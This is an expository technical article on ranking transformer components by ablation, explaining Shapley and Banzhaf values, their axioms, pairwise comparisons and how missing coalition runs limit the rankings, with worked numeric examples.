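# Ranking model components when only some ablations can be run: Shapley, Banzhaf and social ranking axioms

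## Ablation runs as coalitions, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of this work ranks a model's hundreds or thousands of parts by how much they matter for, say, answering an arithmetic question. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this component attribution, to set it alongside attribution to input features and to training data. A common method is to switch parts off and measure how much worse the model performs.

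Switching parts off in groups turns ranking them into the problem of dividing a team's output among its members, given how well each possible sub-team performs. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Two well-known solutions, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, are justified by axioms, but they require a measurement for every possible group of parts, which is too many to make for a neural network of any real size.

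### Components and ablation

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off separately. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which is made of simple units called neurons and processes each position separately. Neurons, heads, blocks and whole layers can all serve as components, so the number of components depends on which the researcher chooses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 heads and MLP blocks combined in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The same model has 239,616 MLP neurons.

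Ablation means replacing a component's output with something that no longer carries its usual information. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so one has to choose a replacement. Li and Janson (2024) formally define the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If A(x) is the component's output on input x, zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the component's output on another input x′ drawn at random.

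Zero is the simplest replacement, but Li and Subramani call it arbitrary, since training does not make 0 a neutral output for a component. Mean and resampled outputs are closer to what the rest of the network normally receives. They also remove less information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. For example, if every prompt is an English question, the ablation keeps whatever the component contributes to handling English questions in general.

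Mean ablation inserts a component's average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of inserting many different activations, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains. If a component outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation inserts 0, which the component never produces. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, and the researcher averages the model's performance over many draws.

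The value that replaces a component's output can itself disrupt the network. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the actual input, from spoofing, where the inserted value makes the rest of the network behave as if the input had been different or incoherent. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a best practice. Because the measurements depend on the replacement method, components can be compared only if the researcher uses the same method throughout.

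### One run, one coalition

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), every head and MLP block has a gate, a number that multiplies its output. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 sets it to zero. The model's weights never change. An ablation run on n components can therefore be written as a string of n ones and zeros.

The components whose gate is 1 form a coalition, the game theory term for a group of players who act together. A coalition contains the components that are kept, whereas ablation papers mostly list the ones they remove, so ablating only head 5 gives the coalition of all the other heads. The value v(S) is the model's measured performance, on test-set accuracy or any other score, when only the components in S are intact.

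Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this set-up to large image-recognition networks, using mean replacement. They did not retrain the network between runs because, they explain, even light retraining for each S would take too much computation. So v(S) describes the original network with parts missing, which may be much worse than the best network one could train from the parts in S.

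Researchers have run every coalition in some small ablation games. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the players are the query, key and value channels of a single attention head, which determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. These three channels give eight coalitions. In each, the channels inside the coalition use activations from the original prompt and the others use activations from an altered one. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) ran all 256 coalitions of eight heads in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

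An even smaller case is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has three components, and it comes from Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social Ranking for Feature Selection*, where the players are input features. Writing v(12) for the value of the coalition of components 1 and 2, the eight values are:

| Components left intact | Value |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 |
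| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 |
| none | 0 |

Components 2 and 3 are interchangeable and redundant. Either one gives the model a score of 7, and having both doesn't raise it. Component 1 is useless alone but raises the score from 7 to 10 when at least one of the others is present.

Suppose a researcher ablates one component at a time. Removing component 1 lowers the model's score by three points. Removing 2 has no effect because 3 compensates for it, and removing 3 has no effect either. Removing 2 and 3 together would lower the score from 10 to 0, but single ablations miss this and make component 1 look like the only one that matters. In Yang's transformers, the heads' one-at-a-time scores correlated at 0.84 with their scores from the full game, so single ablations were a decent but imperfect proxy there.

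### The two formulas

The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the gain in performance from switching i back on when exactly the components in S are intact. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both weighted averages of this gain over every such S, and they differ only in the weights.

The Shapley value of component i, with N for the set of all n components and |S| for the number of components in S, is

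$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{n\,\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of coalitions of size |S| that lack i. Written out, the weight of each gain is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. This is the probability that exactly the components in S are intact when i is switched on, if we start from the fully ablated model and switch the components on one by one in a random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! put the members of S first, then i, then everything else. Each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 therefore gets the same total weight of 1/n, which is split equally among the coalitions of that size.

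The Banzhaf value drops the orders and weights every coalition alike:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The divisor is $2^{n-1}$ because there are that many coalitions without $i$. The average weights them equally, as if a separate fair coin flip decided whether each other component is on.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such indices, plots the two sets of weights for eight players. The empty coalition has a weight of 1/8 in the Shapley value and 1/128 in the Banzhaf value. Any one coalition of three players has a weight of 1/280 in the Shapley value and 1/128 in the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives the most weight to individual runs where almost everything is off or almost everything is on. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, so the middle sizes count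 more in total because they contain more coalitions.

For the three-component example the full calculation fits in a table.

| Component added | Joins coalition | Value before | Value after | Gain | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
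| 2 | none | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Component 1 has a Shapley value of 0 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 2. Components 2 and 3 each have 7/3 + 10/6 = 4. The Banzhaf values are (0 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 for component 1 and (7 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.25 for each of the others.

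The Shapley and Banzhaf values both put components 2 and 3 in a tie at the top and component 1 last, which reverses the ranking from the single ablations. Gourvès and colleagues use this example against the Shapley value. The smallest coalitions that reach 10 are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Because both contain component 1, they argue that someone who wants a small model that still works should put component 1 first.

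### The axioms

Plenty of other weighted averages are possible. The case for these two rests on a short list of conditions that a fair scoring rule should meet:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the components add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the intact model and the fully ablated one. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0 and drop it. In an ablation experiment it may well be positive, since a model that guesses among four options still gets a quarter of them right.
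- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get the same score.
- Null player: if adding i to any coalition leaves its value unchanged, i scores 0. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero.
- Additivity: if the performance measure is a sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores under the two. (Some authors state this as linearity, which also covers multiplying the measure by a constant.)

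Additivity is useful in practice. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but cannot share patient data. Each hospital can score the components on its own cases, and adding a component's scores across hospitals gives its score on all the cases together.

The Shapley value satisfies all four. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry and the null player condition, as Naudot and colleagues record, and additivity, which *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) lists under linearity, but it fails efficiency. In the example, the Shapley values add up to 10, the value of the intact model, while the Banzhaf values add up to 10.75. In a single game, this is mostly harmless for someone who only wants a ranking, because multiplying the three Banzhaf scores by 10/10.75 corrects the sum without changing the order. But the factor changes from one game to the next,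 so the rescaled scores are no longer additive.

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two components are merged so that they are always on or off together, the pair's score equals the sum of their separate scores. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only probabilistic value with this property. Probabilistic values are a family of weighted averages of marginal contributions that includes both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. In the example, merging components 2 and 3 produces a pair that adds 7 on its own and 10 when it joins component 1. With only two players left, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas coincide, and both give the pair 8.5. This equals the sum of the separate Banzhaf values (4.25 + 4.25) but not the sum of the separate Shapley values (4 + 4). Someone deciding whether to ablate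 heads separately or in blocks might reasonably care more about 2-efficiency than about efficiency.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a rule that gives each component one score satisfies the four axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) restates this theorem. The theorem assumes a value for every coalition, because the axioms have to hold for all functions v that give a number to each of the $2^n$ subsets, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states explicitly.

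The standard proof shows where the assumption is needed. The surplus of a coalition is its value minus the surpluses of all the smaller coalitions inside it, or what the coalition achieves beyond what its subgroups account for. In the example, the surpluses are 0, 7 and 7 for the single components, 3 for {1, 2}, 3 for {1, 3}, −7 for the redundant pair {2, 3} and −3 for all three.

Any game is then a sum of simple games, one per coalition T, in which every set that contains T earns T's surplus and every other set earns nothing. In each simple game, the components outside T are null players and score 0. Those inside T are symmetric, so by efficiency they split the surplus equally. By additivity, a component's Shapley value is the sum of its scores in these games. Component 1 gets half of 3, half of 3 and a third of −3, which adds up to 2, as before. Černý (2025), in *A New Value for Cooperative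 Games on Intersection-Closed Systems*, writes the Shapley value in this form.

If one run is missing, the calculation can't be completed, because each surplus depends on the values of all the subsets. The missing value can also change the ranking. If v(23) had been 0 instead of 7, the Shapley values would have been about 4.33, 2.83 and 2.83, and component 1 would have ranked first. A researcher who had the other seven values, and no view about the eighth, could not tell which of the two rankings was right.

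### Why coalitions are missing

In real models far more than one run is missing. GPT-2 small, a common test bed for interpretability research, has twelve layers of twelve heads, so there are 144 heads and $2^{144}$ coalitions, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$. Running them all at a billion runs per second would take around $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Even a million runs would cover only about one coalition in $2 \times 10^{37}$.

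Twenty components require about a million runs, which is still manageable, but each further component doubles that number. The 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B form about $2.8 \times 10^{70}$ coalitions, and Li and Subramani count 1,188 such components in Qwen3 4B. Ghorbani and Zou had 17,216 components in their largest network and estimated the Shapley values from a sample of runs.

The evaluated set, D, is the collection of coalitions whose values have been measured. A coalition S may be outside D because running it would have taken too much compute, in which case v(S) has a definite value that nobody knows, or because S is impossible to form, in which case v(S) is undefined. Game theorists have studied the second case at length. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) gives the example of a hierarchy in which a coalition can form only if the subordinates of its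 members are present. Some coalitions would also be impossible in an ablation study that counted both a whole layer and the heads inside it as components, since no run can keep a head intact while its entire layer is ablated.

A coalition may lack a value because it cannot form or because nobody has measured it. Černý argues that these cases call for different treatment, even though the data look the same, and illustrates this with a three-player game. Each player alone is worth 1, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} are each worth 3, all three together are worth 7, and {1, 2} has no recorded value. If we assume that players 1 and 2 gain nothing extra from each other, player 3 ranks first. That seems fair if 1 and 2 cannot work together, because player 3 is then the only one who can pair with either of the others. If they can, but nobody has measured their joint value, the same assumption is the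 most pessimistic one possible, provided surpluses cannot be negative. If {1, 2} were worth 3, like the other pairs, all three players would rank equally.

Ablation experiments mostly belong to the first case. A researcher can set the gates to any combination of ones and zeros, so every coalition has a value except when components are nested, but there isn't enough computing time to measure them all. Once the replacement and the performance measure are chosen, the Shapley ranking of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small is fixed, though nobody will ever calculate it from the definition. Researchers instead rank the heads using some D that contains a tiny fraction of the coalitions. How far do the axioms still support that ranking, and does it stay consistent when someone adds more runs?

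## Which coalitions decide the order of two components

Ordering two components takes less information than scoring them. Component i ranks above component j if i's score minus j's score is positive, and much of both formulas cancels in the subtraction. This leaves a weighted average of ceteris paribus (CP) comparisons, each of which compares the value of a coalition S with i added to the value of S with j added. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) uses the term for any two coalitions that differ only in which of i and j they contain.

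### Subtracting one value from the other

Let S be a coalition of size s that contains neither i nor j, and let p(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n! be the Shapley weight of a gain from joining a coalition of that size. Two terms in i's Shapley value involve S, one for adding i to S and one for adding i to S ∪ {j}:

$$p(s)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr) + p(s+1)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

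The matching terms in j's Shapley value have i and j swapped:

$$p(s)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr) + p(s+1)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\})\bigr)$$

Both lines contain v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) with the same weights, so these cancel when we subtract. That leaves v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), multiplied by

$$p(s) + p(s+1) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-2)!}{n!}\,\bigl((n-s-1) + (s+1)\bigr) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

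Adding up over every possible S gives the difference between the two Shapley values:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, state this formula for data valuation, where the players are training examples, or the people who supply them, rather than model components. The value of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on its data.

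Two Banzhaf weights of $1/2^{n-1}$ add up to $1/2^{n-2}$, so

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

The weights add up to 1 in both formulas. For Banzhaf, there are $2^{n-2}$ choices of S, each with weight $1/2^{n-2}$. For Shapley, the (n − 2)!/(s!(n − s − 2)!) choices of size s have a total weight of 1/(n − 1), and there are n − 1 possible sizes, from 0 to n − 2.

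In the three-component example, only two CP comparisons compare components 1 and 2, and each has a weight of 1/2 under both values. With S empty, component 1 scores 0 and component 2 scores 7, a difference of −7. With S = {3}, they score 10 and 7, a difference of +3. The average difference is −2, which equals the difference between their Shapley values (2 − 4) and between their Banzhaf values (2.25 − 4.25).

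The derivation doesn't depend on the exact form of p(s), so it works for every semivalue, which is a weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* (Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, 2022) gives the general version, where a CP comparison at S has the weight p(s) + p(s + 1).

All coalitions S of one size have the same weight, so the order of i and j depends only on the average CP difference at each size. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) writes the difference in this form. Large differences can therefore cancel. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) gives a game with four components a, b, c and d in which {a, b} and {c, d} are worth 1, {a, c} and {b, d} are worth −1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Component a does better than d by 1 − (−1) = 2 when paired with b, and worse by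 2 when paired with c. All four components tie under every semivalue, although the model's performance depends heavily on which two are on.

Fried proves that all the semivalues of a game together depend on only n² − n + 1 numbers, which is 20,593 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. This doesn't reduce the number of ablation runs needed, because the numbers are totals over enormous families of coalitions.

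### What a missing run leaves open

Coalitions that contain both i and j, or neither, have no effect on their order, so half of all coalitions are irrelevant to the comparison of any one pair. For a complete ranking, however, almost every coalition matters. Any coalition T other than the empty and the full one contains some component and lacks another, so v(T) affects the order of those two. Merlin, Valognes and Pai (2004) point out in *Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* that only v(∅) and v(N) have no influence on the ranking. A researcher who wants the exact ranking and assumes nothing about v can therefore skip only two of the $2^n$ runs.

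Suppose exactly one coalition T is missing, and it has t members. Each extra unit of v(T) increases the Shapley value of every member of T, relative to every non-member, by (t − 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n − 1)!. The other runs determine the order among the members and among the non-members, but if v(T) can be any number, a member can rank above or below a non-member.

In the example with v(23) missing, components 2 and 3 tie whatever the missing value is. The Shapley difference between components 1 and 2 is (−7 + 10 − v(23))/2, so component 1 ranks first if v(23) is below 3 and last if it is above 3.

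Usually the missing value cannot be any number at all. Accuracy, for instance, lies between 0 and 1, which gives a bound. Let K be the part of φ_i − φ_j that comes from measured coalitions: add the weighted values of those that contain i but not j, and subtract the weighted values of those that contain j but not i. Let m_i be the total weight of the missing coalitions that contain only i of the two, and m_j the total weight of those that contain only j. The missing i-coalitions contribute at least 0 and at most m_i. The missing j-coalitions subtract at least 0 and at most m_j. Therefore

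$$K - m_j \;\le\; \phi_i - \phi_j \;\le\; K + m_i$$

The measured runs are enough to rank i above j if K > m_j, and j above i if K < −m_i. The same bound holds for the Banzhaf value with Banzhaf weights. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) similarly splits individual Shapley values into a part that the known coalitions fix and a part that can vary within a range.

Dividing the scores in the example by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. If {2, 3} is missing, then for components 1 and 2, K = (0 + 1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15, m_1 = 0 and m_2 = 1/2. The difference lies between −0.35 and 0.15, so either could rank higher. If {1, 3} is missing instead, K = (0 − 0.7 − 0.7)/2 = −0.7, m_1 = 1/2 and m_2 = 0. The difference lies between −0.7 and −0.2, so component 2 ranks above component 1 whatever the missing score is.

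The bound is rarely useful when there are many components. The measured i-coalitions have a total weight of 1 − m_i and values of at most 1, so K can't exceed 1 − m_i. K can therefore exceed m_j only if m_i + m_j is below 1. Since the i-coalitions and j-coalitions have a combined weight of 2, the researcher has to measure more than half of that weight, even if every measured coalition with i scores 1 and every measured coalition with j scores 0.

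Deciding the order of one pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes more than $2^{142}$ runs under the Banzhaf value. Under the Shapley value, it takes about $10^{34}$ if the researcher starts with the very small and very large coalitions, which have the most weight per run. Extra assumptions, such as monotonicity (switching a component on never lowers performance), can narrow the range of possible values.

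Someone who only needs the ranking should still work with differences between Shapley values. Computing a separate range for each value and checking whether the ranges overlap includes uncertainty about coalitions that contain both components or neither, which cancels in the difference. If only v(123) is missing in the example, all three Shapley values are unknown, but their order is known. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) defines this difference as the differential Shapley value, which can be calculated without estimating the two values separately.

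The same idea helps when runs are sampled at random. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, study how to find the k players with the highest Shapley values. Their method tests players on shared coalitions, because errors that two players share cancel when the players are compared. Correlation between different players' samples therefore affects the chance of picking the right k players, though it doesn't change the average error of the individual estimates.

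### Ablating one component at a time

Removing one component at a time gives only one CP comparison for each pair i and j, the one where S contains all the other components. Its Shapley weight is 1/(n − 1). For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this is 1/143, and the other 142/143 of the weight is on unobserved comparisons that could favor either head. If performance lies between 0 and 1, these 144 runs cannot determine the Shapley order of any pair of heads, whatever their results. The Banzhaf weight of the same comparison is $1/2^{142}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-43}$.

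Keeping one component at a time gives the comparison at the other extreme, where S is empty. The two designs can give opposite answers. In the three-component example, removing one component at a time puts component 1 first, but keeping one at a time puts it last, because it scores 0 alone and the others score 7. With three components, these are the only two CP comparisons for each pair, and the Shapley and Banzhaf differences are both the average of the two.

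In an example from *Different least square values, different rankings* (Laruelle and Merlin, 2002), one of three salesmen ranks first under the average but not under either design. The salesmen sell the following numbers of cars per day.

| In the showroom | Cars sold |
|---|---|
| Andrew | 2.8 |
| John | 2.6 |
| Robert | 1.6 |
| John and Robert | 8.8 |
| Andrew and Robert | 7.2 |
| Andrew and John | 7.0 |
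| All three | 10 |

Andrew sells the most alone. Sales fall the most when Robert is absent, to 7.0. John is a close second on both measures and has the highest Shapley value, 3.7, compared with 3.3 for Robert and 3.0 for Andrew.

The weight of 1/143 is the worst case, and single ablations may do better on typical games. Merlin and colleagues analyse a model in which players differ only by chance. Each coalition's value is a number that depends on its size, plus independent random noise. With three players, ranking a pair by removing one player at a time gives a different order from Shapley with probability 1/4. Ranking the pair by keeping only one player at a time also differs from Shapley with probability 1/4, and the two single-player orders are unrelated to each other.

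Extending their calculation to 144 components gives almost the same disagreement with the Shapley order, about 25%, which is surprisingly low for a design that covers so little of the weight. There is only one CP comparison with S empty and one with S full, so their noise doesn't average out, while the noise in the huge number of comparisons in between nearly cancels. The two extremes therefore decide most Shapley orders. The cancellation requires independent noise, however. In a network with backup components, many of the comparisons in between may favor the same component, and single ablations would measure none of them.

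### Where the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings differ

The Shapley and Banzhaf values always agree on the order of components in a three-component model, but with four or more components they weight the CP comparisons differently. The table compares components 1 and 2 in a four-component model.

| S | Value of S with 1 | Value of S with 2 | Difference | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
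| none | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | +0.7 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.3 | +0.7 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Shapley difference is −1/3 + 0.7/6 + 0.7/6 = −0.1, which ranks component 2 higher, but the Banzhaf difference is (−1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = +0.1, which ranks component 1 higher. Measuring every coalition would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how much weight to give a comparison in a nearly empty model.

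*Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 1999) shows that Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can be exact opposites when there are more than three players, and that different indices can produce over a trillion different rankings for a single 15-player game. Laruelle and Merlin prove that opposite Shapley and Banzhaf rankings occur even in monotone games. Their proof starts from a game where coalitions of the same size have the same value, then changes the values slightly. They acknowledge that strong reversals might require players who are nearly tied.

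How often the Shapley and Banzhaf values order a pair differently depends on the game. In the random-noise model of Merlin and colleagues, the probability is 0.10 for four players, 0.22 for six and 0.38 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of players grows. At 144 components, the Shapley order of a pair would predict its Banzhaf order about as well as a coin flip. This is expected when the Shapley value depends mostly on comparisons at the smallest and largest coalition sizes, and the Banzhaf value mostly on those at the middle sizes.

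In other games, one component does at least as well as another in every CP comparison. Doignon and colleagues prove that every semivalue then gives the first component at least as high a score as the second, since all the weights are positive. For example, when each player has a fixed number of votes and a motion passes above some threshold, swapping a player for one with more votes never turns a win into a loss.

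The Shapley and Banzhaf values also rank Canadian provinces differently under a real proposal. In 1971 a conference in Victoria proposed that amendments to the Canadian constitution should need the approval of Ontario, Quebec, two of the four maritime provinces, and either British Columbia and one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. Merlin and colleagues reproduce the resulting power shares. Each prairie province ranks above each maritime province under the Shapley value (4.17% to 2.98%) but below it under the Banzhaf value (5.45% to 5.94%).

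The reason is easiest to see without Ontario and Quebec, which every winning coalition must contain. Among the other eight provinces, a maritime province turns a losing coalition into a winning one in 24 cases and a prairie province in 22, so the Banzhaf value favours the maritime province. But the prairie province's cases include more large coalitions. One has seven members and five times the Shapley weight of a case with four or five.

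The choice of weights also affects how well a ranking withstands measurement noise. Wang and Jia trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds and found that the Shapley rankings of training images were almost unrelated across runs, with an average rank correlation of about 0.04. They also found that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value can always tolerate the largest error in the measured values without reversing a pair, provided the pair's average CP difference is at least some amount τ at every size. Its equal weights give every run the same small influence. Under the Shapley value, an error in one extreme run can shift the difference by 1/(n − 1) of the error.

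This is a reason to prefer Banzhaf when the values are noisy, though a weaker one for ablation than for data valuation. Ablation studies that keep the network's weights fixed have no randomness from retraining, only from the test inputs and any randomly drawn replacements. The guarantee also applies only to pairs where one component is ahead at every coalition size, and without noise the Shapley and Banzhaf values order those pairs the same way.

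### Rankings that depend only on the order of coalitions

A researcher may trust that one ablated model is better than another without trusting the exact scores. Doignon and colleagues call a game stable for an index if changing the coalitions' values without reordering the coalitions never changes how the index ranks the players. Games with two players are stable for every semivalue, as are games with only two distinct values, such as votes that pass or fail. The Victoria scheme is such a vote, so it is stable for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, even though they rank its players differently.

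Stability can fail even with only three players and three distinct values. One of Doignon and colleagues' examples has the same order of coalitions as the three-component model here, and they show that this game is unstable for every semivalue. If the top score rises from 10 to 15, the coalitions stay in the same order, but the CP differences between components 1 and 2 become −7 and +8, and component 1 moves from last place to first.

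They also give an exact test that uses a pass-fail game for each cutoff, in which coalitions at or above the cutoff pass and all others fail. Component i stays at or above j under all order-preserving changes if and only if i scores at least as high as j in every one of these games. In the example, a cutoff of 7 favours component 2, because {2} and {2, 3} both pass while {1} fails. A cutoff of 10 favours component 1, because {1, 3} passes and {2, 3} fails.

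For the Banzhaf value, the test compares the sorted values of all coalitions with i but not j to the sorted values of all coalitions with j but not i. Component i passes if each entry in its list is at least as high as the entry in the same position in j's. Here the lists are 0, 10 for component 1 and 7, 7 for component 2, so neither component passes. Like CP majority, a rule that counts how many CP comparisons favour each component, the test depends only on the order of the coalitions.

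Experiments in data valuation suggest that instability is common in practice. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that changing the performance measure can considerably shift the rank of the median training example. The Banzhaf ranking was much steadier than the Shapley ranking under one of the three kinds of change tested, but about as unstable under the other two. One of those two was a monotonic transformation of the measure. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), Banzhaf rankings were the most robust to a switch between measures. Their advantage apparently depends on which measures one considers. Ablation researchers also have to choose a measure, such as accuracy or the probability of the correct answer.

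A stable ranking can still change when coalitions are missing, because the definition of stability lets the values vary but assumes that the order of all $2^n$ coalitions is known. Doignon and colleagues leave for future research the games where only some coalitions can form.

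## Estimating or bounding the missing coalitions

Game theorists call a game incomplete if every coalition has a value but only some of the values are known, as in most ablation studies. They have developed rules that score the components from the known values alone, and methods for bounding the scores that the complete game would give. They set v(∅) to 0, which an ablation researcher can do by subtracting the fully ablated model's value from every coalition's value.

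### Willson's value

Willson introduced incomplete games in *A value for partially defined cooperative games* (1993), along with a modified Shapley value for them. It builds on another way to write the ordinary Shapley value. For each coalition size m, take the average value of the coalitions of that size that contain component i, and subtract the average value of those that don't. The Shapley value is the sum of these differences over all sizes, divided by n. Willson's version, the reduced Shapley value, leaves out the sizes that nobody has measured:

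$$\psi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m \in M} \Bigl( \operatorname*{avg}_{|S|=m,\; i \in S} v(S) \;-\; \operatorname*{avg}_{|S|=m,\; i \notin S} v(S) \Bigr)$$

M is the set of measured sizes. The researcher must have run the intact model, and for every other size must have run either all the coalitions or none. (At size n every coalition contains i, so there is nothing to subtract.)

Housman (2001) explains in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* that leaving out a size amounts to assuming that all coalitions of that size have the same value. Every CP comparison at that size then counts as a tie. If a researcher has ablated one component at a time, the difference between the reduced values of i and j is the difference between their single-ablation effects, divided by n − 1. Willson's value therefore gives the same ranking as the single ablations.

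In the three-component example, suppose we know only the empty, two-component and full coalitions. The reduced values are about 4.33 for component 1 and 2.83 for each of the others. These values rank component 1 first, although it ranks last in the complete game.

Willson proved that the reduced Shapley value is the only rule that divides v(N) among the players and is linear, symmetric and monotone. Monotone means, roughly, that a player's score can't fall if its contributions between consecutive measured sizes don't fall. Housman shows that without monotonicity, the rule has one free weight for each measured size except n. Any choice of weights gives a linear and symmetric rule, and the ranking can depend on the choice. Even in the complete three-component game, component 1 moves ahead of component 2 if size 2 has more than 7/3 times the weight of size 1.

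The null player condition fixes these weights in Shapley's theorem, but the reduced value can violate that condition. Suppose a model with three components scores 1 when component 1 is intact and 0 otherwise. If only the pairs and the full coalition are measured, component 1 gets 2/3 and the two useless components get 1/6 each. This also violates Housman's formulation independence, which requires that if every coalition containing i gains a fixed amount, i's score rises by exactly that amount and no other score changes. Housman shows that formulation independence generally conflicts with Willson's monotonicity, and considers formulation independence more important.

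Housman also gives a six-player game in which the values of coalitions of sizes 3 and 4 are unknown. If two separate groups can never do worse by joining, the known values determine all the missing ones. The Shapley values are then 62 for player 1, 14 for each of players 2 to 5, and 2 for player 6. Willson's reduced value gives 41, 17 and 11. The order is the same, so the example counts more against using the reduced value to estimate the scores than against using it to rank the players.

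### Ranges over all possible extensions

More recent work mostly looks at every complete game that matches the known values. Such a game is called an extension. Without further assumptions a missing value could be any number, so researchers restrict the search to a class of games. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* uses four common ones:

- Monotone: switching a component on never lowers the value.
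- Superadditive: two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as separately, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).
- Convex: the gain from adding a component never shrinks when more of the others are on.
- Positive: no coalition has a negative surplus.

Every positive game is convex, and every convex game is superadditive. Positive games are also monotone.

Take the three-component example again, with only the empty, two-component and full coalitions known. Half the sum of the two CP differences gives

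$$\phi_2 - \phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(2) - v(1) + 7 - 10\bigr)$$

If values lie between 0 and 10, v(2) − v(1) can be anything from −10 to 10, and the Shapley difference lies between −6.5 and 3.5. If v is also monotone, v(2) can't exceed v(23), which is 7, so the Shapley difference lies between −6.5 and 2. Either component could still rank first. The true difference is 2, the upper end of this range.

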